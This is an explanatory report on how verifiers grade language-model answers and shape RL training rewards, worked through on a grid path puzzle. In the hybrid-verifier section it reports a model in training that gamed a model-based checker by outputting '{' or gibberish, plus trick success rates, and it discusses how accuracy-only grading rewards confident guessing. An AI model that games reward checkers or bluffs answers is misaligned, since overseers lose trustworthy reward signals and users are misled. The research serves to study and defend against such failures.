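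In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5 per cent of the answers one verifier rejected were correct. This is a share of rejections, although the paper's summary suggests a share of all replies. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 correct answers and rejects 10 others, of which 4 are correct. Then 40 per cent of its rejections are mistakes, but it has rejected only 4 of the 94 correct answers. In the study, the most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

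He, Liu and colleagues compared five verifiers before training their Skywork models. One lost an exponent while parsing, and the one that Xu and colleagues studied sometimes stalled. Two others made more errors of both kinds than Math-Verify, which the team chose. Math-Verify could still change the meaning of the reference answer unless the team first put it in the LaTeX box that models use for final answers. They give no error rates for this comparison, and they used earlier versions of Math-Verify than Xin did, so their preference for it does not contradict her results.

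### Using a model as the verifier

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule for it. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to recheck only the answers that the rule-based verifier rejects, which increased the resources needed for training by about 6 per cent. Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement, which they call a *hybrid verifier*. Averaged over their four datasets, adding a small off-the-shelf model raised recall from about 93 to 96 per cent, but the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 99.5 to about 98 per cent.

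The hybrid also gave better results in training. A model trained with it averaged 57.3 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 per cent for one trained with the rules alone.

Huang and colleagues then trained the small checking model further to make it more accurate. It did better on their fixed set of replies, but when they used it to reward another model during training, the reward suddenly rose after about 450 rounds while GPT-4o's ratings of the same replies fell. The model being trained was earning the reward by writing a single "{" or a long run of gibberish.

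A hybrid is vulnerable to this because it gives every answer that the rules reject, including nonsense, a second check. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of checking models. Symbols such as "{" fooled their specially trained checker 29.5 per cent of the time and the off-the-shelf version 23.6 per cent. The model in training had not exploited the off-the-shelf version, perhaps because it was too weak to find the trick. A training run without visible cheating is therefore poor evidence that a checker is safe.

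Checkers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. The same symbols fooled one of them only 0.2 per cent of the time, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout a training run. Huang and colleagues advise using rules alone where they are accurate and rarely reject correct answers, and a hybrid where good rules are not available. If a model is needed, they recommend one that gives its verdict directly.

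By that advice, a path puzzle should be graded by rules alone, because a program can check a route completely. If some replies are hard to read, a model could copy out the route for the program to grade. The model should see only the reply, because it might correct the route while copying if it also saw the grid. A reply of "{" would then give the program no route to check.

### What a strict format avoids

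Many of these faults disappear if the prompt specifies the answer's format. *SPaRC* and *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) both tell the model to write four hash signs followed by its path as a list of coordinates. For the grid in the running example, a simpler format would be a last line such as "ROUTE: RDDR", with R for right and D for down.

| Fault | Effect of the format |
|---|---|
| The verifier takes the wrong number | Avoided, because it reads only what follows the last "ROUTE:" |
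| A full stop follows the answer | Still possible, but the verifier can safely remove it |
| The verifier misreads a thousands separator | Avoided, because it adds up the route itself |
| Row and column are swapped | Avoided, because the letters name directions |
| The reply stops early | Still possible, but the missing line reveals it |

The answer format can itself cause errors. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the instructions showed the format with a placeholder for the answer. Four of the ten models copied the placeholder, continued writing the instructions or returned mostly empty replies. All four gave valid replies once the researchers removed the placeholder.

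A strict format also requires the model to follow an instruction as well as find a path, and failing to follow it can greatly lower the model's measured accuracy. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. Llama-3 70B got the format wrong on over 60 per cent of the mathematics problems. Its measured accuracy was 30.4 points too low, and unreadable answers accounted for 29.0 of those points.

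Researchers disagree about whether such replies should count as wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue that formatting is a real skill but should not distort measurements of other skills. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) takes a similar view of small differences such as bold type, and would test formatting separately. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. The team first improved its extraction code, then inspected 160 of the replies that the code still could not read and found no valid final answer in any of them.

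For a path puzzle, the verifier can ignore differences that leave the route clear, such as bold type, lower-case letters or spaces between the moves. If a reply could be read as two different routes, the verifier should give no credit. Publishing the share of unreadable replies beside the score shows readers how much of a model's failure comes from the format.

The developer can also test the finished verifier with Xin's method. A program takes an optimal route for each of a thousand grids and writes it in every form that the verifier should accept, and any rejection is a bug. The program then does the same with routes that are legal but not optimal, all of which the verifier should reject.

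## What does a score from exact-answer grading show about a model?

A verifier that rejects some correct answers lowers the scores it produces, and its error rates show by how much. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of puzzles it really answers correctly. Let FN be the verifier's false-negative rate and FP its false-positive rate. The verifier accepts a share 1 − FN of the correct answers and a share FP of the wrong ones, so

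observed accuracy = (1 − FN) × a + FP × (1 − a) = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × a

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of sensitivity (1 − FN) and specificity (1 − FP), the words doctors use for medical tests.

Suppose the false-negative rate is 14 per cent, about what Huang and colleagues measured for their simplest verifier, and the false-positive rate is zero. A model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent then scores 0.86 × 90 = 77.4 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent scores 68.8 per cent. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.6.

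Solving the formula for *a* recovers the true accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a sample of answers whose correct labels are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works badly for a poor verifier because the denominator is small. If a verifier rejects half of the correct answers and accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the denominator is 0.2, so a 1-point error in the observed score moves the estimate by 5 points.

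Using one correction for several models assumes that the verifier errs equally often on all of them. Suppose the 90 per cent model writes its answers in unusual forms and the verifier rejects 14 per cent of its correct ones, while the 80 per cent model writes plainly and has only 2 per cent rejected. They score 77.4 and 78.4 per cent, so the worse model ranks first. Correcting both scores with the same error rates leaves them in the wrong order. This can easily happen, since Huang and colleagues found that verifiers rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. The developer has to measure the error rates for each model separately.

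For a path puzzle, a strict answer format and a path check can bring both rates close to zero. The score is then the share of puzzles for which the model gave an optimal route, but it does not show how the model found those routes.

### Different methods, same answer

Consider a 2-by-2 grid:

```
2 1
3 5
```

The two routes through a 2-by-2 grid differ in only one cell, so stepping to the neighbour with the lower number always gives the optimum. A model that applies only this rule scores 100 per cent on these grids.

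With a third column added, the model would still get most answers right. On a grid with two rows and three columns, the rule fails only if it goes down first and then loses more in the next column than it saved. If the numbers are random from 1 to 9 and the rule goes right when the neighbours tie, this happens in about 8 per cent of grids, so the model would score about 92 per cent.

The running grid does catch the rule, which returns 15 instead of 11. But it misses two other shortcuts. One applies the same rule backwards from the finish, and the other adds up only the two routes along the edges of the grid and reports the lower total. This grid catches all three:

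```
2 1 3
5 4 6
2 2 1
```

| Method | Running grid | New grid |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 11 | 10 |
| Cheaper neighbour, from the start | 15 | 13 |
| Cheaper neighbour, from the finish | 11 | 12 |
| Better of the two edge routes | 11 | 12 |

A puzzle's author can find such grids automatically by writing each suspected shortcut as a short program and running it beside the reference solver. The puzzles on which the shortcut and the solver disagree form a separate test set. A model that scores 95 per cent overall but 20 per cent on that set is probably using a shortcut, and its wrong answers may show which one. On the new grid, an answer of 13 suggests that the model followed the cheaper-neighbour rule from the start.

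The author can also change one number and ask the model again. Raising the centre of the new grid from 4 to 7 raises the optimum from 10 to 12, but the shortcuts all give the same answers as before because their routes don't use the centre. A model that answers 12 both times has probably ignored that cell.

These tests can only rule out shortcuts that somebody has thought of. They also cannot distinguish between two correct methods, since listing every route and dynamic programming (DP) give the same answer on every grid. The amount of work might distinguish them, because between a 3-by-3 and a 10-by-10 grid, the number of routes rises from 6 to 48,620, while the number of cells in the DP table rises from 9 to 100. If a model's working grows much faster than the table, the model is probably not using DP.

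### Why longer working helped a small model

Alberghi and colleagues chose the method each model learned from, and their models did better after learning from backtracking (depth-first) examples than from DP examples. Each model was a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with 28.5 million parameters. Each training example contained a graph, a trace of a solver's steps and the best path. The DP traces averaged 33 steps and the depth-first traces 58, but both kinds of model learned from the same total of 128 million tokens.

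Extra room to compute does not seem to explain, on its own, why the extra steps helped. In one further experiment, repeating every DP step raised the average to 65 steps but made the model slightly less accurate. In another, traces that explored the graph in random order averaged 43 steps, more than the DP traces, but gave the worst results of the three orders.

Alberghi and colleagues suggest that depth-first traces are easier to predict because each step usually continues the one before. The model assigned higher probabilities to the next token on those traces than on random-order traces. This is a correlation across a few kinds of trace in one small model, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

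The answer check could show only which model found the best path more often. To look for a reason, the researchers needed control over the training data, access to the model's probabilities, and a program to analyse the traces. With that program, they also found that the depth-first model changed suddenly early in the second pass through the training data. The share of its steps that used the best partial paths rose from 50 to 98 per cent, and the share whose stated cost matched the path rose from 33 to 97 per cent.

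The experiment also shows how much a score can depend on how a model chooses each token. One model had learned from DP traces with randomly repeated steps. When it always chose the most likely next token, it often got stuck repeating itself and found the best path only 18 per cent of the time. With some randomness in its choices, the same model found it 81 per cent of the time.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

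A model can also reach the right answer through working that contains an error. This became important in a dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Researchers had compared models before and after training using *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the right final answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes their finding that training can raise the score on a single attempt, but that the untrained model may solve more problems when both get many attempts.

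Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, first released in 2025, that many of the untrained model's correct answers were lucky. One competition problem involves a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the problem does not say, and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

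Their measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the working a model writes before its answer) are correct. Checking every solution by hand would have cost too much, so a language model with 8 billion parameters judged each one three times. The researchers applied three different rules, accepting the reasoning if at least one, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. They also inspected by hand some of the problems that had a few correct answers but no approved reasoning.

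On two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the untrained model caught up with the trained one under Pass@K but stayed behind under CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. Training had not eliminated bad reasoning, however. On training questions that the trained model almost always answered correctly, the judge typically approved the reasoning behind only about 70 per cent of the correct answers.

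In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether such a judge detects errors. They damaged 720 correct solutions with simple text edits, then gave them to the original judge and two larger models.

| Version of the solution | Original judge accepted (%) | Qwen3.6 accepted (%) | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 98 | 93 |
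| One number in the working changed | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Answer changed everywhere it appeared | 62 | 54 | 25 |

Changing a number in the working made almost no difference to whether the judges accepted a solution. Qwen3.6 and V4-Flash rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but accepted more of them when the same wrong answer also appeared in the working. They seem to have checked mainly whether the working agreed with the answer. The original judge accepted most wrong answers whether or not the working contained the same error.

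Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the new measure now adds little to Pass@k. With 64 attempts, it averaged 19.7 points below Pass@k for an older generation of models, but only 4.1 points below for newer ones. The gap is smaller partly because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves just one of its correct solutions, and the newer models usually produce dozens.

The edits were mild, and a single altered number in a long solution may not affect the argument. The team did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. The audit also does not overturn the cases Wen and colleagues inspected themselves, so models certainly do reach right answers through wrong reasoning. How often they do so is much less certain, because a judge that misses planted errors probably misses natural ones too.

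If a model writes its steps for a path puzzle in a fixed format, a program can check every partial path and its cost, so no model has to judge the reasoning. Alberghi and colleagues' program did this. But the written steps may still not be what led the model to its answer.

### Near misses and sudden jumps

Exact-answer grading also hides differences among wrong answers. Suppose a model has the same probability of choosing each move correctly, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the route wrong. Its chance of producing a perfect route is then that probability raised to the power of the number of moves.

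| Correct moves (%) | 3-by-3 grid, 4 moves (% solved) | 10-by-10 grid, 18 moves (% solved) | 80-by-80 grid, 158 moves (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 66 | 15 | under 0.01 |
| 95 | 81 | 40 | 0.03 |
| 99 | 96 | 83 | 20 |
| 99.9 | 99.6 | 98 | 85 |

Someone who tested only on 80-by-80 grids would see no progress between the first two rows, and then the model would suddenly seem able to solve the puzzle. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the figures are only illustrative, but small gains in reliability do produce large jumps in the score when answers are long.

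This effect was central to a debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' results. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps in performance came from the scoring. According to a summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the performance curves became smooth when the three researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous measures.

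Other studies found jumps even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. It measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually even while the model's first choice is still wrong. This measure also began to improve only after the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. In Alberghi and colleagues' path-finding experiment, the depth-first model's training error, which is continuous, often fell suddenly.

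Both sides can be right, since a scoring rule can create a jump and a model can also change abruptly. A researcher can tell which has happened on a path puzzle by plotting a gradual measure, such as the share of correct moves, beside the exact score. The exact score may still be more useful, because a route that is 95 per cent correct may not reach the destination.

A low score can also come from a model that was far from succeeding. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models explored mazes, some with switches and gates, step by step and solved 6 of 150. The median distance from the goal was 47.5 actions, and no failed attempt ended within three actions of the goal.

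### Why guessing pays

A model that cannot solve a puzzle can guess or answer "I don't know". Exact-answer grading gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but cannot lower it. This holds even for a guess at the running example grid's total that has a one-in-five chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that grading for accuracy alone is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Developers choose among models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so they tend to keep those that guess well. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

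One example is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce false answers on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice and gave a final answer only if the two answers agreed. This reduced wrong answers in every model but also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

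They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point and a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. With t = 0.75 it costs 3 points, although the 2025 version misprints this as 2.

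Suppose one model answers 100 grids and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Another gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Exact-answer grading puts the first model ahead, 60 to 55. If each wrong answer loses a point, the second leads, 50 to 20. Which ranking is better depends on how much a wrong route would harm the person using it, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty.

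For path puzzles, "I don't know" can also discard useful information. A model may have found a legal route that totals 13 without being able to rule out a better one. The most helpful reply gives the route and says that it may not be the best. A path check grades only the route, so including that caveat doesn't improve the score. Reasoning Gym's "infeasible" option does not solve this problem, because it is a claim that no route exists, which the verifier can mark wrong.

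### How current models do on path puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) reports an early test on a dynamic programming problem, which was to choose numbers from a list with the highest possible total without choosing two adjacent numbers. A version of GPT-3 trained on the task was almost perfect on lists no longer than those in its training, but failed on longer ones.

By spring 2026, the best models could solve most mazes of moderate size. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of 100 mazes, from 5-by-5 to 13-by-13, and asked for the shortest path. The prompt forbade code and other tools, which would have made the puzzles trivial. A reply had to state whether a route existed and, if so, give the correct length and a path matching one on a stored list of shortest paths.

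| Model | Mazes solved from pictures, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 96 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning effort | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 31 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.7's score reflects how well it reads images more than how well it finds paths. When Rodríguez Salgado gave it the same mazes as text, it solved 90. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 6 as images and 80 as text.

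The easiest mazes were a poor test of path-finding. GPT-5.5 without reasoning solved all 8 nearly empty mazes, but only 2 of 15 where walls filled a quarter of the cells. Models without reasoning also tended to assume that a route existed. On 28 mazes with no route, GPT-5.4 wrongly claimed there was one 25 times without reasoning and 6 times with it.

On ten harder 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved four, three of which had no route. It ran out of tokens on two others, so the score partly reflects the 8,192-token limit. On three more, it gave the correct length but a path that was not on the stored list. A value match would have accepted those three and raised the score to seven. The three paths may have been correct, because the list held at most 50 shortest paths per maze and a large maze can have more. Tracing each path through the maze would have shown whether it was correct.

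Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models turn the picture into a text grid and then try paths one after another. Claude's visible working supports this. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is indirect. It solves more mazes when it is allowed to reason for longer, and it fails on long routes. Trying paths one by one could explain both results, but so could a more systematic search written out in words.

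A high score on one kind of maze may not carry over to another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes five picture puzzles that involve tracing a path through a maze. GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude Fable 5 solved none of them, Claude Opus 4.7 solved one, and three people solved all five. Five puzzles are too few for a precise comparison, but GPT-5.5 did far worse on them than its 96 per cent on the other mazes would suggest.

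Models can also do well on long problems given as text. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found optimal plans on problems so complex that conventional planning programs failed. Some of those programs guarantee the shortest plan but ran out of memory, and others give up that guarantee for speed.

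## What does a model learn from all-or-nothing reward, and what does partial credit change?

Once the verifier has scored a model's rollouts, the training program has to decide how much more or less likely to make each one. A common method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same puzzle. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO's comparison within the group makes this second model unnecessary.

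For each rollout, GRPO computes an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of eight rollouts finds a route of 11 through the grid in the running example, and the verifier gives it 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = +2.65 and each failed one has −0.38. Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

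| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. A rare success gets a strong push, and so does a rare failure.

All failures in a group get the same advantage, so a legal route totalling 13 is treated the same as a route with a diagonal step. The advantage also applies to the whole text of a rollout. If the successful attempt added two cells wrongly and then corrected itself, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Separating helpful steps from incidental ones takes training on many puzzles.

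Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups with a single success. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, skipped this step when they trained models to write fast programs, because a program can look fast due to timing noise. A path puzzle has no timing noise, but lucky guesses cause the same problem. If the verifier checks only the total and a model guesses 11 on one attempt but fails the other seven, the guess gets the full +2.65.

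The standard formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in a failed 10,000-token attempt gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a failed 1,000-token attempt. Chambon and colleagues divided by a fixed number instead, because they wanted to penalise long, aimless failures more heavily.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the puzzle, however close some of the attempts came. The same happens when all eight succeed.

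All eight attempts in a group often get the same reward when a puzzle is very hard or very easy for the model. A model that solves a puzzle 10 per cent of the time fails all eight attempts in 43 per cent of groups, and one that solves it 1 per cent of the time does so in 92 per cent. Likewise, a model that solves it 90 per cent of the time succeeds on all eight attempts in 43 per cent of groups, and one that solves it 99 per cent of the time does so in 92 per cent. On an 80-by-80 grid, a model that gets 95 per cent of its moves right would produce a perfect route in only about one group in 400.

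In an extreme case from another field, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that only 21 of 6,000 answers earned anything under a pass/fail reward. Some answers that met about nine-tenths of the criteria got zero. Chambon and colleagues found that 40 to 50 per cent of groups could give no signal early in training when the reward was all-or-nothing.

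One remedy is to sample more attempts per puzzle. With 16 attempts instead of eight, the model that succeeds one time in a hundred has at least one success in 15 per cent of groups instead of 8 per cent. Another is to discard groups with identical rewards and draw more puzzles until the batch is full. Zeng and colleagues do this, sampling attempts at 384 puzzles at a time to fill a batch of 128. The discarded attempts still take computing time, and generating attempts is usually the slowest part of training.

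Choosing puzzles of the right difficulty from the start takes less compute. In the system that Zeng and colleagues built, each environment starts at level 0. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest level in use (128 by default), the program checks the model's accuracy at that level and adds the next level if accuracy is at least 90 per cent. It draws puzzles evenly from the levels in use and keeps only the top four levels. If the level set a grid's side length, starting from 3-by-3, the model might later be working on grids from 5-by-5 to 8-by-8. The rule only raises the difficulty, so it cannot help a model that fails every puzzle at level 0.

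To test the rule, they trained a model to sort lists and to multiply, and compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges. With a low fixed range, the share of puzzles that gave any signal eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered them all. With a high fixed range, some puzzles still gave a signal, but far fewer than with adaptive difficulty. A developer could perhaps tune the range by hand for one environment, but doing so for 256 would be impractical, because after 400 training steps the highest level in use varied from 0 to 12 across environments.

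The main experiment started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had already been trained until it stopped improving. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points and used about 1,100 hours of processor time. Continuing the original training raised the score by 0.49 points and used 3,600 hours. The two runs differed in their training problems as well as in how difficulty was chosen, so adaptive difficulty may account for only part of the gain.

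Stojanovski and colleagues saw a similar benefit on a much simpler task, spelling words backwards. A model that started with three-letter words, and moved to longer ones when it did well, learned faster than one trained on all lengths from the start. It also performed better at the end of training, even on the longest words.

### Which near misses deserve credit?

Partial credit is another way to get a signal from a group with no perfect answer. A verifier can base it on the route or on the reported number, and the two give very different rewards. The *quality ratio* divides the optimum by the total of the model's route. For one counting task, Zeng and colleagues instead reward closeness to the right number with the formula (min/max)^10, which divides the smaller of the true and reported numbers by the larger and raises the result to the tenth power. Applied to the running grid, the rules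 would give:

| Model's answer | Exact grading | Quality ratio of the route | (min/max)^10 of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route of 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The number 12, with no route | 0 | no credit | 0.42 |
| A route of 13 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| A route of 15 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| A route of 18 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Under the closeness formula, an answer of 12 earns more than twice as much as 13, even though no legal route totals 12 and a model can reach 13 by following a legal route and adding it up correctly. The formula also gives more credit for the same size of error as totals grow. If the optimum on a larger grid is 60, an answer of 61 earns 0.85, so a model that guessed the typical optimum well would earn most of the reward.

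In the counting task, the model counts the arrangements of a list that meet certain conditions. It outputs only a number, so the verifier can grade only that number. A path puzzle can require the route, and partial credit should then go to legal routes rather than to numbers close to the correct answer.

The verifier has to check that a path is legal before scoring it. A path that cuts diagonally through the centre of the grid visits 2, 5 and 2, for a total of 9. Its ratio would be 11/9 = 1.22, so a verifier that didn't check the moves would give this illegal path a higher reward than the optimum.

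Any path that visits every point once solves the Hamiltonian path problem, so there are no legal but imperfect solutions to reward. Zeng and colleagues instead reward the share of links in the model's path that exist in the graph, raised to the fifth power. A path through five points with one of its four links missing earns 0.24, but a path through 23 points with one of its 22 links missing earns 0.79. The fifth power therefore discourages near misses much less on large graphs.

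The quality ratio has its own weakness because it depends on the size of the numbers in the grid. Adding 10 to every cell of the running example's grid raises every route's total by 50, so the routes keep the same ranking. But the greedy route's total rises from 15 to 65, against an optimum of 61, and its ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.94.

A reward formula that Zeng and colleagues use for the task of finding a curve's minimum avoids this. It takes the fraction of the possible improvement over a simple starting point that the model achieved and raises it to the fifth power. With the greedy route as the starting point, a route of 15 earns 0, a route of 13 earns about 0.03 because it achieves half of the possible improvement, and a route of 11 earns 1. Adding 10 to every cell changes none of these rewards.

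### Rewarding quality on hard problems

In *Forge*, the most relevant large experiment, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten NP-hard tasks, including the travelling salesman problem. Exact solutions are often infeasible to compute at these problem sizes, so they measured solution quality against a heuristic's answer.

Their reward gives a reply +1 for the right format or −1 for the wrong one. It then subtracts 1.5 if the solution is illegal or adds the solution's quality ratio if it is legal. On the running grid, with the optimum as the reference, a properly formatted illegal path would score −0.5, the worst legal route 1.61, the greedy route 1.73 and an optimal route 2. Going from an illegal path to the worst legal route would therefore raise the reward by 2.11, and going from there to the optimum would add only 0.39.

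The 1,000 test problems were larger than those in training. Illegal solutions count as zero in the average quality ratio, so dividing that average by the share of legal solutions gives a rough average for the legal ones alone.

| Model | Legal solutions (%) | Quality ratio (%) | Quality ratio of legal solutions (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29.6 | 14.6 | 49 |
| Trained with binary reward | 86.6 | 17.8 | 21 |
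| Trained with quality-aware reward | 93.1 | 46.6 | 50 |
| Trained to imitate a stronger model | 56.8 | 43.0 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 62.1 | 36.2 | 58 |

The paper's summary gives GPT-4o's scores as 29.6 and 14.6 per cent, but those belong to the untrained Qwen model.

Quality-aware reward did far better than binary reward, but the binary reward was probably given for any legal solution, not only for the exact optimum. When Li and colleagues discuss this comparison, they warn about rewards that give a fixed 1.0 for any legal solution, and the scores are consistent with such a reward. In many of these tasks, a poor legal solution is easy to find. For example, a knapsack with one small item in it breaks no rules. Giving the same reward for every legal solution does not train a model to find better ones, and the quality of the model's legal solutions fell from 49 to 21 per cent. The experiment therefore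 shows that rewarding legality alone produces poor solutions, but it does not test a reward for the exact optimum.

Quality-aware training brought the figure back to 50 per cent, about the same as for the untrained model. The two averages cover different problems, because the trained model solves many that the untrained one could not, and these may be harder. Still, most of the trained model's gain came from breaking fewer rules.

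This is clearest for routes. In a separate run on the travelling salesman problem alone, the best model's tours were all legal, but their quality ratio averaged 29 per cent. A tour with that ratio is about 3.4 times as long as the heuristic's. The introduction to *Forge* calls a valid route three times longer than necessary "functionally useless".

The earlier paper *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ten tasks and reward formula and reports the same main scores, so it is not independent confirmation. But it does show how including the heuristic's answers in the reward affected results on the travelling salesman problem. The model's quality ratio rose from 25.6 per cent without them to between 26.9 and 29.0 per cent with them, depending on the mix of easy and hard problems.

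### Does partial credit make models settle for less?

The tours may be long because the model learned to produce any legal tour, or because it was unable to find shorter ones, since the tests had 45 to 55 cities and training limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, but the arithmetic of GRPO shows how the first could happen.

Suppose eight attempts at the example grid produce one route of 11, one of 13, four greedy routes of 15 and two illegal paths, and all eight are in the right format. The table compares exact grading, the *Forge* reward and a third scheme from Lin and colleagues.

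| Attempt | Number | Advantage, exact grading | Advantage, *Forge* reward | Advantage, winner-heavy ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route of 11 | 1 | +2.65 | +0.78 | +1.0 |
| Route of 13 | 1 | −0.38 | +0.62 | +0.5 |
| Route of 15 | 4 | −0.38 | +0.51 | 0 |
| Illegal path | 2 | −0.38 | −1.73 | −1.0 |

Under the *Forge* reward, the greedy route scores above the group's average because the illegal paths lower that average. Each of the four greedy attempts gets a smaller push than the optimal one, but their pushes total 2.05, compared with 0.78 for the optimal attempt. Lin and colleagues call this *frequency dominance*, where a common mediocre solution can outweigh a rare better one.

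The effect fades once the model stops breaking the rules. If the two illegal paths become greedy routes, the advantage of a greedy route falls to −0.52 and the advantage of the optimal route rises to +2.42. Quality-aware reward can therefore teach legality first and quality later. But a model that already takes the greedy route every time gets no signal from either reward, because all its attempts receive the same score.

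Lin and colleagues designed their winner-heavy scheme to prevent frequency dominance. It ranks the attempts, assigns 1 to the best, spreads the other valid ones between −0.5 and 0.5, and assigns −1 to invalid ones. Tied attempts share their average rank, so the four greedy routes get zero here. The scheme uses these values directly as advantages.

The tests used programming contests whose problems have no known best answer. The model writes a program to solve an optimisation problem, and a judge scores the program's solutions. Each model was trained on 12 contests and then tested on a separate contest benchmark, where a higher rating is better.

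| Reward | Qwen3-8B rating | GLM-Z1-9B rating |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 845 | 805 |
| Raw score | 903 | 886 |
| Best attempt gets 1, the rest 0 | 926 | 915 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 931 |
| Winner-heavy ranks | 987 | 962 |

Rewarding only the best attempt worked better than using raw scores as rewards, and adding a bonus for the winner improved the ranking scheme by about 30 points on both models. Both comparisons favour a clear gap between the reward for the best solution and the rewards for the others. The evidence for also rewarding the other attempts is less clear. Ranking with a winner's bonus beat rewarding only the best attempt by 61 and 47 points, but the ranking scheme also compares programs separately on each test problem, while the winner-only scheme adds up raw scores first, which lets problems with large scores dominate. The best attempt is also only the best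 in its group and may be far from optimal.

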